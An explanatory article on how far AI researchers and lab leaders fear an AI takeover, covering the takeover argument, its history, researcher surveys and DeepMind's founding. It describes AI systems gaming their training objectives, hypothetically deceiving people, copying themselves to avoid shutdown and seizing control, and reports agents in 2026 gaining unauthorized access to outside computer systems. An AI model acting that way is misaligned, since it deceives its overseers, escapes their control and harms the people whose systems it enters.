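# Fear of AI Takeover Among the People Who Build AI

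## What do people in AI fear, and where did the fear come from?

Many of the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems say that the technology could escape human control and kill or disempower humanity. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which places extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies are frontier labs, meaning that they train the most capable AI models of their time, and they have continued to do so since signing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026, though many colleagues with similar worries have stayed. "No other human activity poses this level of danger," he wrote on the social network X, as Axios reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

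An outsider may reasonably wonder how people can fear an AI takeover and still work on AI. This is hard to understand partly because "fear of AI" covers several largely unrelated beliefs.

### What would count as a takeover

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive control over the world against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. It is one form of existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes existential risk from catastrophic risk, where the harm reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population but civilisation can recover.

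Misuse differs from AI takeover because a person chooses to do the harm. A terrorist who designs a pathogen with an AI model's help might kill as many people as a rogue AI, but the model may have worked exactly as its developers designed it. In a concentration of power, one person, company or state uses obedient AI to dominate everyone else. Grey and Segerie class this as a systemic risk, meaning one that arises from AI's place in society, and they count a permanent totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe. They also class mass unemployment as a systemic risk, although people can lose their wages to machines while elected governments remain in control.

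The distinctions matter because a remedy for one risk can worsen another. Perfectly obedient AI would end the danger of takeover, but it might make a dictator impossible to overthrow. The categories also overlap in practice. For example, a company that rushes a system out to beat its competitors has less time to find out what the system will do. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category.

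People in the field often summarise these fears as one number, p(doom), which is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People use different time spans and mean different outcomes. Axios notes that some mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over it. Axios lists Elon Musk at around 20% and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10% to 25%, but these estimates may not refer to the same outcome or time span.

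### Why some researchers expect one

The argument starts with how AI systems are trained. Developers reward a system for outputs that score well rather than writing out its aims line by line, and it may learn to raise the score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Grey and Segerie call this specification gaming, and stress that it happens despite good intentions. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, an outsider's summary of the case, includes a reason to expect alignment to fail by default: the things humans value are a tiny subset of what is possible, so an aim that nobody has carefully matched to human wishes will probably miss them.

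An odd aim that would be a nuisance in a weak AI system becomes dangerous in a strong one, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money, more computers and fewer people able to switch the system off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this with an AI whose task is to make paperclips. The task has nothing to do with people, but they could interrupt it, and they occupy land and use materials that could go into paperclips. The blogger Sean Goedecke writes in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that an AI might kill people to stop them getting in its way, or incidentally, the way road builders pave over an anthill.

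The usual explanation of how a computer program could come to outmatch eight billion people is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans at nearly all intellectual work, would by definition match them at AI research too. It could then help to produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all such work. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist and the most influential early writer on the danger, wrote that past some threshold an AI can strongly and sustainably improve itself, and its abilities then shoot up towards the limits of its hardware. He supported this with arithmetic about speed. A processor running at two gigahertz performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations, one after another, in a week, and about 10<sup>19</sup>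 in a century. A week and a century are hardly comparable for a person, but these totals differ only by a factor of a few thousand, so there is no obvious reason why the climb should happen at a pace that people can follow.

Critics object to different parts of the argument. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, grants that a superintelligence could probably kill us but complains that the book leaves later premises unstated and barely defended. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, said in Axios that any estimate of the probability of doom is a wild guess and that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

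Many newcomers ask why somebody would not just turn the AI off. Goedecke replies that an AI able to build a plague could also pretend to be curing cancer, or copy itself to a datacentre where nobody would interfere. His reply is strongest if these abilities arrive quickly. If they arrive slowly, developers should see clumsy attempts at deception well before competent ones, and have a chance to respond. Goedecke names Paul Christiano as the main proponent of this slow-takeoff view, but Christiano no longer seems to find it very reassuring. Goedecke reports that he joined OpenAI in September 2026, citing rapid acceleration and a risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

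### Three things called fear

A researcher who says that she fears a takeover may be reporting a probability, a feeling or a reason for acting. Three colleagues at one lab could each have a different one of these without the other two. The first might put the chance of takeover at 15% but sleep soundly and work on faster training methods because the problems are interesting and the pay is good. The second might think the chance is negligible but lie awake over it, as some people do before a flight. The third might expect no disaster and feel no dread, but give part of his salary to safety research for the same reason that he insures his house.

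Yudkowsky has described something close to the first condition in himself. Around 2001 he accepted that an AI's aims needed deliberate design, but he later recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that he did not emotionally believe the project could fail. He compared himself to a teenager who knows about car accidents but doesn't wear a seat belt. He suspected the same of other AGI researchers, who he thought could vividly picture a headline announcing that a rival had built AGI first, but not billions of deaths from their own mistake. He conceded that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking. If he was right, fear of losing a race could drive a researcher's decisions even when she sincerely believes that a deadly mistake would be worse.

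People can also act on a risk before they are convinced of it. Katja Grace, who later led surveys of AI researchers, writes in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that in 2009 she went to live for some months among people who worried about AI, though she was "not very convinced" herself. In 2014 she co-founded AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, because the risk seemed "at least fairly plausibly" the most important thing to work on. A p(doom) estimate would not have predicted that she would base a career on such a modest belief.

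Feelings influence p(doom) estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, gives a p(doom) of 10% to 20%, and told CNN that people who offer such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling", according to Axios. In a 2023 Good Morning America headline, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, admitted to being "a little bit scared of this". A passing remark like that is very different from existential-risk anxiety, the persistent distress about a possible end of humanity that some AI workers describe. This anxiety is not a clinical diagnosis, and a person can have it without thinking the end is probable.

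### From Good to the 2023 statement

Writers worried about thinking machines well before anyone could build one. The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler predicted a time when machines would "hold the real supremacy over the world", as Gray (2023) recalls in *The human era is ending*. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing called the prospect of machines outthinking people "certainly something which can give us anxiety", even though he imagined keeping them subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments. Wilks (2019) quotes the passage in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*.

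The modern argument comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who broke German codes with Turing during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with a claim that sounds strange beside the warnings that followed: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

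The documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that later writers usually drop both the opening sentence and the proviso. Barrat thinks, though this is partly a guess, that Good wanted the machine because he saw humanity facing problems it could not solve, including the nuclear arms race, and had watched computers help to defeat Nazi Germany. Good told an interviewer in 1996 that his study of artificial neural networks had led him to write the paper, in which he bet that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

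By 1998 Good had reversed his position. In an autobiographical note quoted by Gray, he wrote in the third person that he suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would keep humanity from preventing a takeover by the machines, and added, "He thinks we are lemmings." Both of his positions now have adherents inside the same AI companies.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, introduced younger readers to Good's intelligence explosion, which he called the Singularity. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's "tool", any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. One of Vinge's young readers was Yudkowsky. According to the New Statesman (2025), he had left mainstream education after a burnout at 11, and by his late teens he was posting on message boards for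 people who hoped to surpass the human condition through technology. In *Sites*, an archived mailing-list post from November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web page that offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

Yudkowsky had two main reasons for hurrying to build a superintelligence. He assumed that it would work out what is morally right and be bound by it, so building one could not be a mistake. He also feared that nanoweapons, built at the scale of molecules, might arrive first and wipe out intelligent life on Earth, as he explains in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Fear of a different technology was therefore already pushing him to build AI sooner. Yudkowsky (1999) set out the steps to the Singularity in *The Plan to Singularity* and proposed an institution to carry them out. The Singularity Institute followed in July 2000.

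In late 2002, by his own account, Yudkowsky concluded that his 1997 designs would have killed everyone, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything. "I knew I had to stop," he wrote. The institute also changed direction. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives its purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

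Much of this story comes from Yudkowsky, who told it years later to draw a lesson and says he does not trust his reconstruction of his younger self's reasoning. His 1996 post and 1999 plan are better evidence because he wrote them at the time, and they leave no doubt that he once wanted AI built quickly. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky calls his former self an "accelerationist", the label for people who want AI built faster. He has not given up the goal, and adds that he and Soares would think it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. Opponents who call him a "doomer", a mostly hostile word for someone who expects AI catastrophe, tend to miss this.

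Bostrom came out of the same circles. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and was studying existential risks by 2001, according to the profile *The Misfit Prodigy*. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to readers outside the transhumanist community. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a discussion of the book, traces the idea of machines that boost their own intelligence back to Good. Grace, who ran an online reading group on *Superintelligence* that year, remembers the scene in 2009 as about twenty worried people in the South Bay, south of San Francisco. The worry is older than DeepMind (2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021), though the dates alone cannot show that it motivated their founders.

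By 2023, the worry had reached the top of the industry. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and professors from Chinese universities. The organisers verified signatures by email or personal contact, and noted in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed.

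By signing, these people publicly called extinction from AI a serious risk. The sentence they signed gives no probability or date, so the signatures are little evidence of how likely each person thought extinction was. It also doesn't mention takeover, so somebody worried only about AI-designed pathogens could have signed it sincerely. The sentence contains no request to stop work on AI. Musk and thousands of others had signed an open letter in March 2023 demanding that the labs pause their work, but the labs continued.

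Real incidents joined the theoretical arguments about AI takeover in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real computer systems. In September, Axios described recent agents as acting "autonomously and maliciously", but a break-in alone cannot establish this, because it does not reveal what caused it. Axios also cited the International AI Safety Report for 2026, which judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, resisting shutdown and gaining access to real-world systems. The summer's disclosures are most relevant to the last of these abilities.

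## How many people who work on AI fear a takeover?

In December 2024, about half of the researchers who answered a large survey gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. Six months earlier, only about 3% of those who answered another large survey had named existential risk as their greatest worry. The two teams asked different questions, one about how likely a disaster is and the other about what worries researchers most, so neither result shows that most AI researchers dread the end of humanity or that hardly any of them think about it.

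Both teams wrote to people who publish research papers. Frontier labs publish less than they used to, so their staff are harder to reach this way, and the evidence about their views is much weaker.

### The probabilities that researchers give

AI Impacts, a research project co-founded by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it invited about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, and roughly one in seven took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of these 2,778 researchers. Nearly all the questions match those in the earlier surveys, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so new wording is unlikely to explain changes in the answers over time.

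One question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 researchers who received it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). At least half of them said 5% or less, but a minority gave very large probabilities, which raised the mean to about three times the median.

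Grace's team gave other researchers reworded versions of the question. When it added a time limit of 100 years, the median stayed at 5% and the mean was 14.4%, a figure that people sometimes quote as the answer to the general question. When it named the cause as human inability to control advanced AI systems, the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%. This version is the closest to a question about AI takeover. Its median was twice the median for the general question, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment and so can't be likelier than all of them together. The estimates were probably higher because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

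AI Impacts ran the next wave of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, describes the method and results. The team sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six leading venues in 2023 and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. Removing people it had invited by mistake left 1,580. On the general question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, which 1,489 people answered, the mean was 18.2%. About 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

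The median doubled in a little over a year, but a small change of opinion can produce that, because many people answer such questions in round numbers like 1%, 5% and 10%, and the median tends to jump from one to the next. Only 51% of answers were 10% or above, so the median would have been lower if two people in every hundred had written 5% instead. The mean rose by only about two percentage points between the waves. Researchers probably became somewhat more worried in 2024, but it would be wrong to say that they became twice as worried.

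Their forecasts of AI progress also changed. In 2023 they gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a year later they moved the date to 2042. But when asked in 2024 about the automation of every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. It is hard to see why machines that can do every task more cheaply would need another 56 years to do every job. The survey team says the reason for the gap is unclear, though differences in definition and framing may contribute. If wording does explain the gap, it could presumably also change estimates of the probability of extinction by a few percentage points.

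None of these numbers is strictly a probability of takeover. A researcher who mainly fears misuse could give a high answer to the general question. Another might expect people to survive but permanently lose power, a possibility campaigners sometimes leave out. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Yudkowsky's institute is now called, described the median view of surveyed researchers as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". Some of the researchers behind that median may think extinction very unlikely but permanent disempowerment much more likely.

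People can see a high risk from AI and still be optimistic about it overall. In the 2023 wave, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) thought that asking for probabilities hid the variety of researchers' concerns. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they instead asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024, they wrote to 99,516 randomly chosen authors who had posted AI-related papers online between January 2020 and February 2024. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the survey. The final data cover 4,260 people,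 about 4% of those invited. Roughly 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

The team read the 3,718 written answers and sorted each into up to three of 51 categories. It placed 3.4% of them under existential risk. Even the most common worry, malicious use, appeared in only 10.6% of answers. Misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%) came next.

The team may have counted some people who fear a takeover in other categories. It had separate categories for "disempowerment", at 1.0%, and "alignment and control", at 4.0%, which included a worry about high-stakes decisions by AI that may not share our interests. The three categories add up to 8.4%, or less if some answers fell into more than one. In Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the researcher who did most of the sorting acknowledges that the 3% figure "doesn't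 tell the full story". Even so, 8% is a small minority, and O'Donovan and colleagues are right that most researchers' main concern is something else.

A typical researcher could give human extinction or disempowerment a 5% chance and still name misinformation as her main worry. In this invented example, a hundred researchers answer both the AI Impacts question and the UCL question.

| Number of researchers | Probability each gives to extinction or disempowerment | Number who name existential risk as their main worry |
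|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 0 |
| 20 | 5% | 0 |
| 20 | 20% | 1 |
| 20 | 50% | 2 |

If the hundred line up by the probability they give, the middle two both say 5%, so the median is 5%. The mean is (40 × 1 + 20 × 5 + 20 × 20 + 20 × 50) / 100 = 15.4%, close to the real mean of 16.2%. Forty of the hundred give the disaster at least a 10% chance, but only three name existential risk as their biggest worry.

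The people in the example need not be confused. A researcher who says 5% thinks the disaster will probably never happen, while a faked video may have fooled her father last week. One who says 50% may expect a person to cause the catastrophe on purpose and so write "bad actors", which the UCL team would classify as malicious use. Another may believe his 50% but not feel afraid, like the colleague in the previous section who sleeps soundly.

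In a small survey from October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to AI papers. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. When asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use and 28.2% chose structural effects such as the concentration of power. Fewer chose misaligned AI.

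Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% of the Cybernews respondents wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. With only 103 respondents, chance alone could move these percentages by about ten points in either direction. Cybernews also ran the survey a few weeks after Coxon's resignation had put extinction in the news, which may have affected the answers. The survey is therefore better evidence that people can hold these opinions together than of how common the opinions are.

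Mixed feelings are also common in larger samples. In the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, who classed 41% of the scientists as ambivalent because they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

### Did the questions produce the answers?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of them come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that can outperform humans at every task. Not every researcher accepts this,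 and Dietterich thinks almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubts that most respondents analyzed the risks carefully before giving a number, and would rather fund research that assesses each risk and benefit.

His complaint about assumptions barely affects the 5% median, because respondents to the general extinction question don't have to assume that such a machine will exist. A researcher who thinks it impossible can answer 0%. His doubt about careful analysis is more serious. A chemist can draw on many past reactions to estimate whether a new one will explode, but AI researchers have no past cases of superintelligence to draw on. So although the survey is good evidence of researchers' beliefs, it is weak evidence of what will happen.

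Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objects that it invites speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. The criticism is fair, but naming one might not have lowered the estimates. When Grace's team named loss of control as the mechanism, researchers gave higher probabilities.

Grace replies that it matters whether AI researchers consider existential risk a real concern, and that the subject deserves "at least one survey", though not to the exclusion of everything else. Some critics also point to her project's funding from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a major threat. Grace answers that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction, and that beliefs within her team vary more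 than people think. She adds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people have underestimated the method's robustness because they misunderstood it. O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL are not neutral either. They call existential risks "speculative" and argue that the AI Impacts framing undermines the value of its findings.

"I don't know" answers and refusals are a bigger problem for both teams than hostile wording, because about nine in ten of the people they wrote to never replied.

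If people who worry about AI were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, a survey could find that half of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of disaster when the true share was a third. If worried people were half as likely to reply, the true share would be two-thirds. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation because she does not usually do extra work for strangers. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people, who get less email, and people who are keen to be heard.

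The choice of people surveyed can matter a lot. In one extreme case, the organisers of a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard University asked their audience a version of the AI Impacts question before it began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean answer of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. The organisers had changed the wording slightly and asked more than two years later, but they think self-selection probably explains part of the gap. People who attend such an event are likely to take the risk seriously already.

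The definition of a catastrophe matters just as much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts thought 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. But the examples of a catastrophic outcome included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a bad cyberattack or a stock market crash could cause while humans stayed in charge. A headline about experts who expect an "AI catastrophe" could refer to a loss like that or to human extinction.

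### Why researchers disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) investigates what separates worried researchers from sceptical ones. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

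Their answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also tended to want AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

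Many people do not fit neatly into either cluster. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone can reasonably believe that a risk is exaggerated but still serious enough to warrant concern.

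Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence. This is the idea behind Bostrom's paperclip example, that AI systems with very different aims would all have reason to avoid being switched off. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field's abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" the idea, but that figure leaves out people who had only heard the name or knew a little about it.

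People who knew these ideas were less sceptical. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some people are sceptical because they don't know the arguments rather than because they reject them.

Another explanation is that people who already worry about AI read about AI safety. Field also recruited most of his safety researchers through a fellowship on the subject, so some of the link between knowledge and worry may come from how he found them. The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

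Field's own experiment also gives his explanation little support. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four texts, including a summary of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and he detected no significant difference between the texts' effects. If sceptics had just never heard the argument, one might expect a good summary to persuade a few of them. But a few minutes of reading is a weak test, and a longer course might do more.

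Belief in AGI seems to matter too. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable. About 5% of these believers named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, against 1% of those who disagreed. The believers were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but the figures don't show whether those who named these risks shared that view, because the difference could come entirely from the other 95%.

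### Engineers and company researchers

AI Impacts and UCL invited only people who had published papers, so their surveys leave out programmers who build products with AI but have never published. The closest substitutes are the respondents who publish and work for companies, and they seem no more worried about extinction than academics. According to Karanam, 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main worry, and this share was consistent between industry and academia. Researchers at companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype as their own main concern (7%, against 4% elsewhere).

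Field's fewer than twenty industry respondents were slightly more inclined than the academics to think catastrophic risks are overstated. They averaged 3.57 on his five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. With so few people, the gap between industry and academia could easily be chance. Both groups differed much more from the safety researchers, which suggests that a person's job within AI may predict their fears better than whether they work for a company or a university.

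These results may not apply to ordinary engineers. An engineer who connects chatbots to billing systems may never have thought about takeover, or may fear it more than the researchers do because AI agents have come to do much of the engineer's own work in the past year. These surveys don't show which is more common.

### Staff at the frontier labs

None of the surveys above drew a representative sample of frontier-lab staff. The AI Impacts team thinks these staff are probably under-represented in its data, because the labs publish less and less in the conferences and journals it samples from. It is hard to guess which way this biases the result. People who expect AI to become very powerful may be more likely both to join a frontier lab and to fear what it builds, but those who fear it most may refuse to work there.

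Signatures on open letters are one substitute for a survey. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter about the speed of AI development, had more than 1,100 signers at launch and 1,386 later, so public concern about the pace extends well beyond a few famous names. We can't work out from this what share of lab staff are concerned, because the count omits people who read the letter and disagreed. Some signers might want a slower pace because they fear engineered pathogens or mass unemployment, without expecting a takeover. Some frightened employees might not sign because they want to protect their jobs or think that letters achieve nothing.

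In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom spoke openly about human extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade calls the sample unrepresentative. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Only one of the twelve had worked at Anthropic. If Field's respondents are any guide, a sample with many safety researchers will sound far more worried than the engineers at the same companies.

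Several insiders and prominent researchers have given numerical estimates of the risk. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, posted his after Coxon resigned (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called his own estimate "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists the estimates of Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams, and *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times) includes Hinton's most recent one.

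| Person | Affiliation | Estimate of human extinction from AI | Time span or condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None given | The Jerusalem Post |
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | More than 10% | Within the next decade | Los Angeles Times |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Formerly Google | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | Within a decade | International Business Times |
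| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None given | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Marcus Williams | OpenAI | 70%, reportedly | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |

Averaging these estimates would be a mistake. Williams's 70% applies only if governments and companies fail to act, so his overall figure may be much lower if he expects them to act. Irving gives no deadline, and a 50% chance of extinction at some point is very different from a 50% chance by 2030. Hinton adds that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Others give no number. Christiano warned only of a "meaningful risk" of loss of control, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

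Such estimates also change as people repeat them. Hubinger gave a personal estimate for the next ten years, but the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article attributes it to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and shortens the period to "this decade", which has only about four years left.

Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but his claim that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade is one person's impression of his colleagues. He also wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", so even by his account the belief is not universal. Some staff at each of the three labs, including senior technical people, think extinction is likely enough to be alarming, but it is unknown whether they make up a tenth of the staff or most of it.

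### The heads of the labs

Among lab leaders, Axios lists a p(doom) of 10% to 25% for Amodei and around 20% for Musk. These figures would not stand out among published researchers. About half of those in the latest AI Impacts survey gave at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%, although they may have had a different outcome in mind than the lab leaders.

Other leaders disagree. LeCun thinks people exaggerate the risk of a takeover. He told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger" because AI will come to control what information people see.

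Even the leaders who speak of extinction may not mainly fear a takeover. Axios has reported that lab leaders privately name an engineered pathogen as their biggest worry. If a person engineers it, that is misuse rather than takeover, so a leader could sincerely give a p(doom) of 20% while thinking that most of the danger comes from people misusing AI.

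## Did fear lead people to found and fund the leading AI labs?

A lab leader who gives a p(doom) of 20% in 2026 may have started the company for reasons other than fear. Founders tend to remember their motives as better than they were, and some of OpenAI's founders have disputed theirs in court since 2024. Their writings from the time, especially private ones, are better evidence than their later statements.

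Fear of AI helped start most of the leading labs, but the founders feared different things. Some feared that AI would take over, whoever built it, while others feared that a rival would use obedient AI to dominate everyone else. A founder could also combine these fears and worry that a careless rival would lose control of its AI. In private emails, founders often named the rival without explaining what they feared the rival would do wrong.

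### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. Few investors took the idea seriously at the time.

Legg made the clearest early statements about the danger. He ended his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), by suggesting that careful preparation might avert a disaster and bring great prosperity. In the undated *Interview with Shane Legg*, Despres asked him what he was working on. Legg listed several interests, starting with cognitive bias in financial markets and ending with the safety of advanced AI.

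In June 2011, within about a year of starting a company to build human-level AI, Legg publicly answered written questions about AI risk from a member of the online forum LessWrong. He called AI his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. When asked how likely human extinction was soon after the arrival of human-level AI, he suggested anything from 5% to 50% and added that nobody had a good estimate. Later that year, also in public, he gave 2025 as the most likely date for human-level AI.

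DeepMind found its first large investor, Peter Thiel, through people who worried about AI. ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), which carries reporting by The New York Times based on more than 80 interviews, reports that Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, was funding Yudkowsky's institute and its annual conference on the Singularity. One of Hassabis's co-founders already knew Yudkowsky and got the team speaking slots at the conference, which led to an invitation to a party at Thiel's house in San Francisco. There, Yudkowsky, who had believed for years that a badly designed AGI would kill everyone, introduced Hassabis to Thiel.

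Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting, where he talked to Thiel about chess. Thiel invited the founders back the next day, and he and his venture capital firm soon agreed to invest £1.4 million (about $2.25 million). Thiel was fascinated by the Singularity, but he also invested in start-ups for a living, and nothing in this account suggests that he was afraid.

Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who made his fortune at Skype, is a better example of a worried investor. He had read Yudkowsky's essays and was funding work on existential risk when he invested in DeepMind. He has said he wanted a voice on safety inside the companies that might build AGI. Although he gave this explanation later, his donations at the time support it, because he could not profit from them.

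Elon Musk invested in DeepMind after a conversation with Hassabis in about 2012. Over lunch at SpaceX, Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there and destroy them too. According to ABS News Service, Musk had not thought of this danger, and he soon invested to be closer to the technology. He may have done so out of fear, but he may also have hoped to steer the technology or profit from it. When Google bought DeepMind, Musk made money but lost what influence he had.

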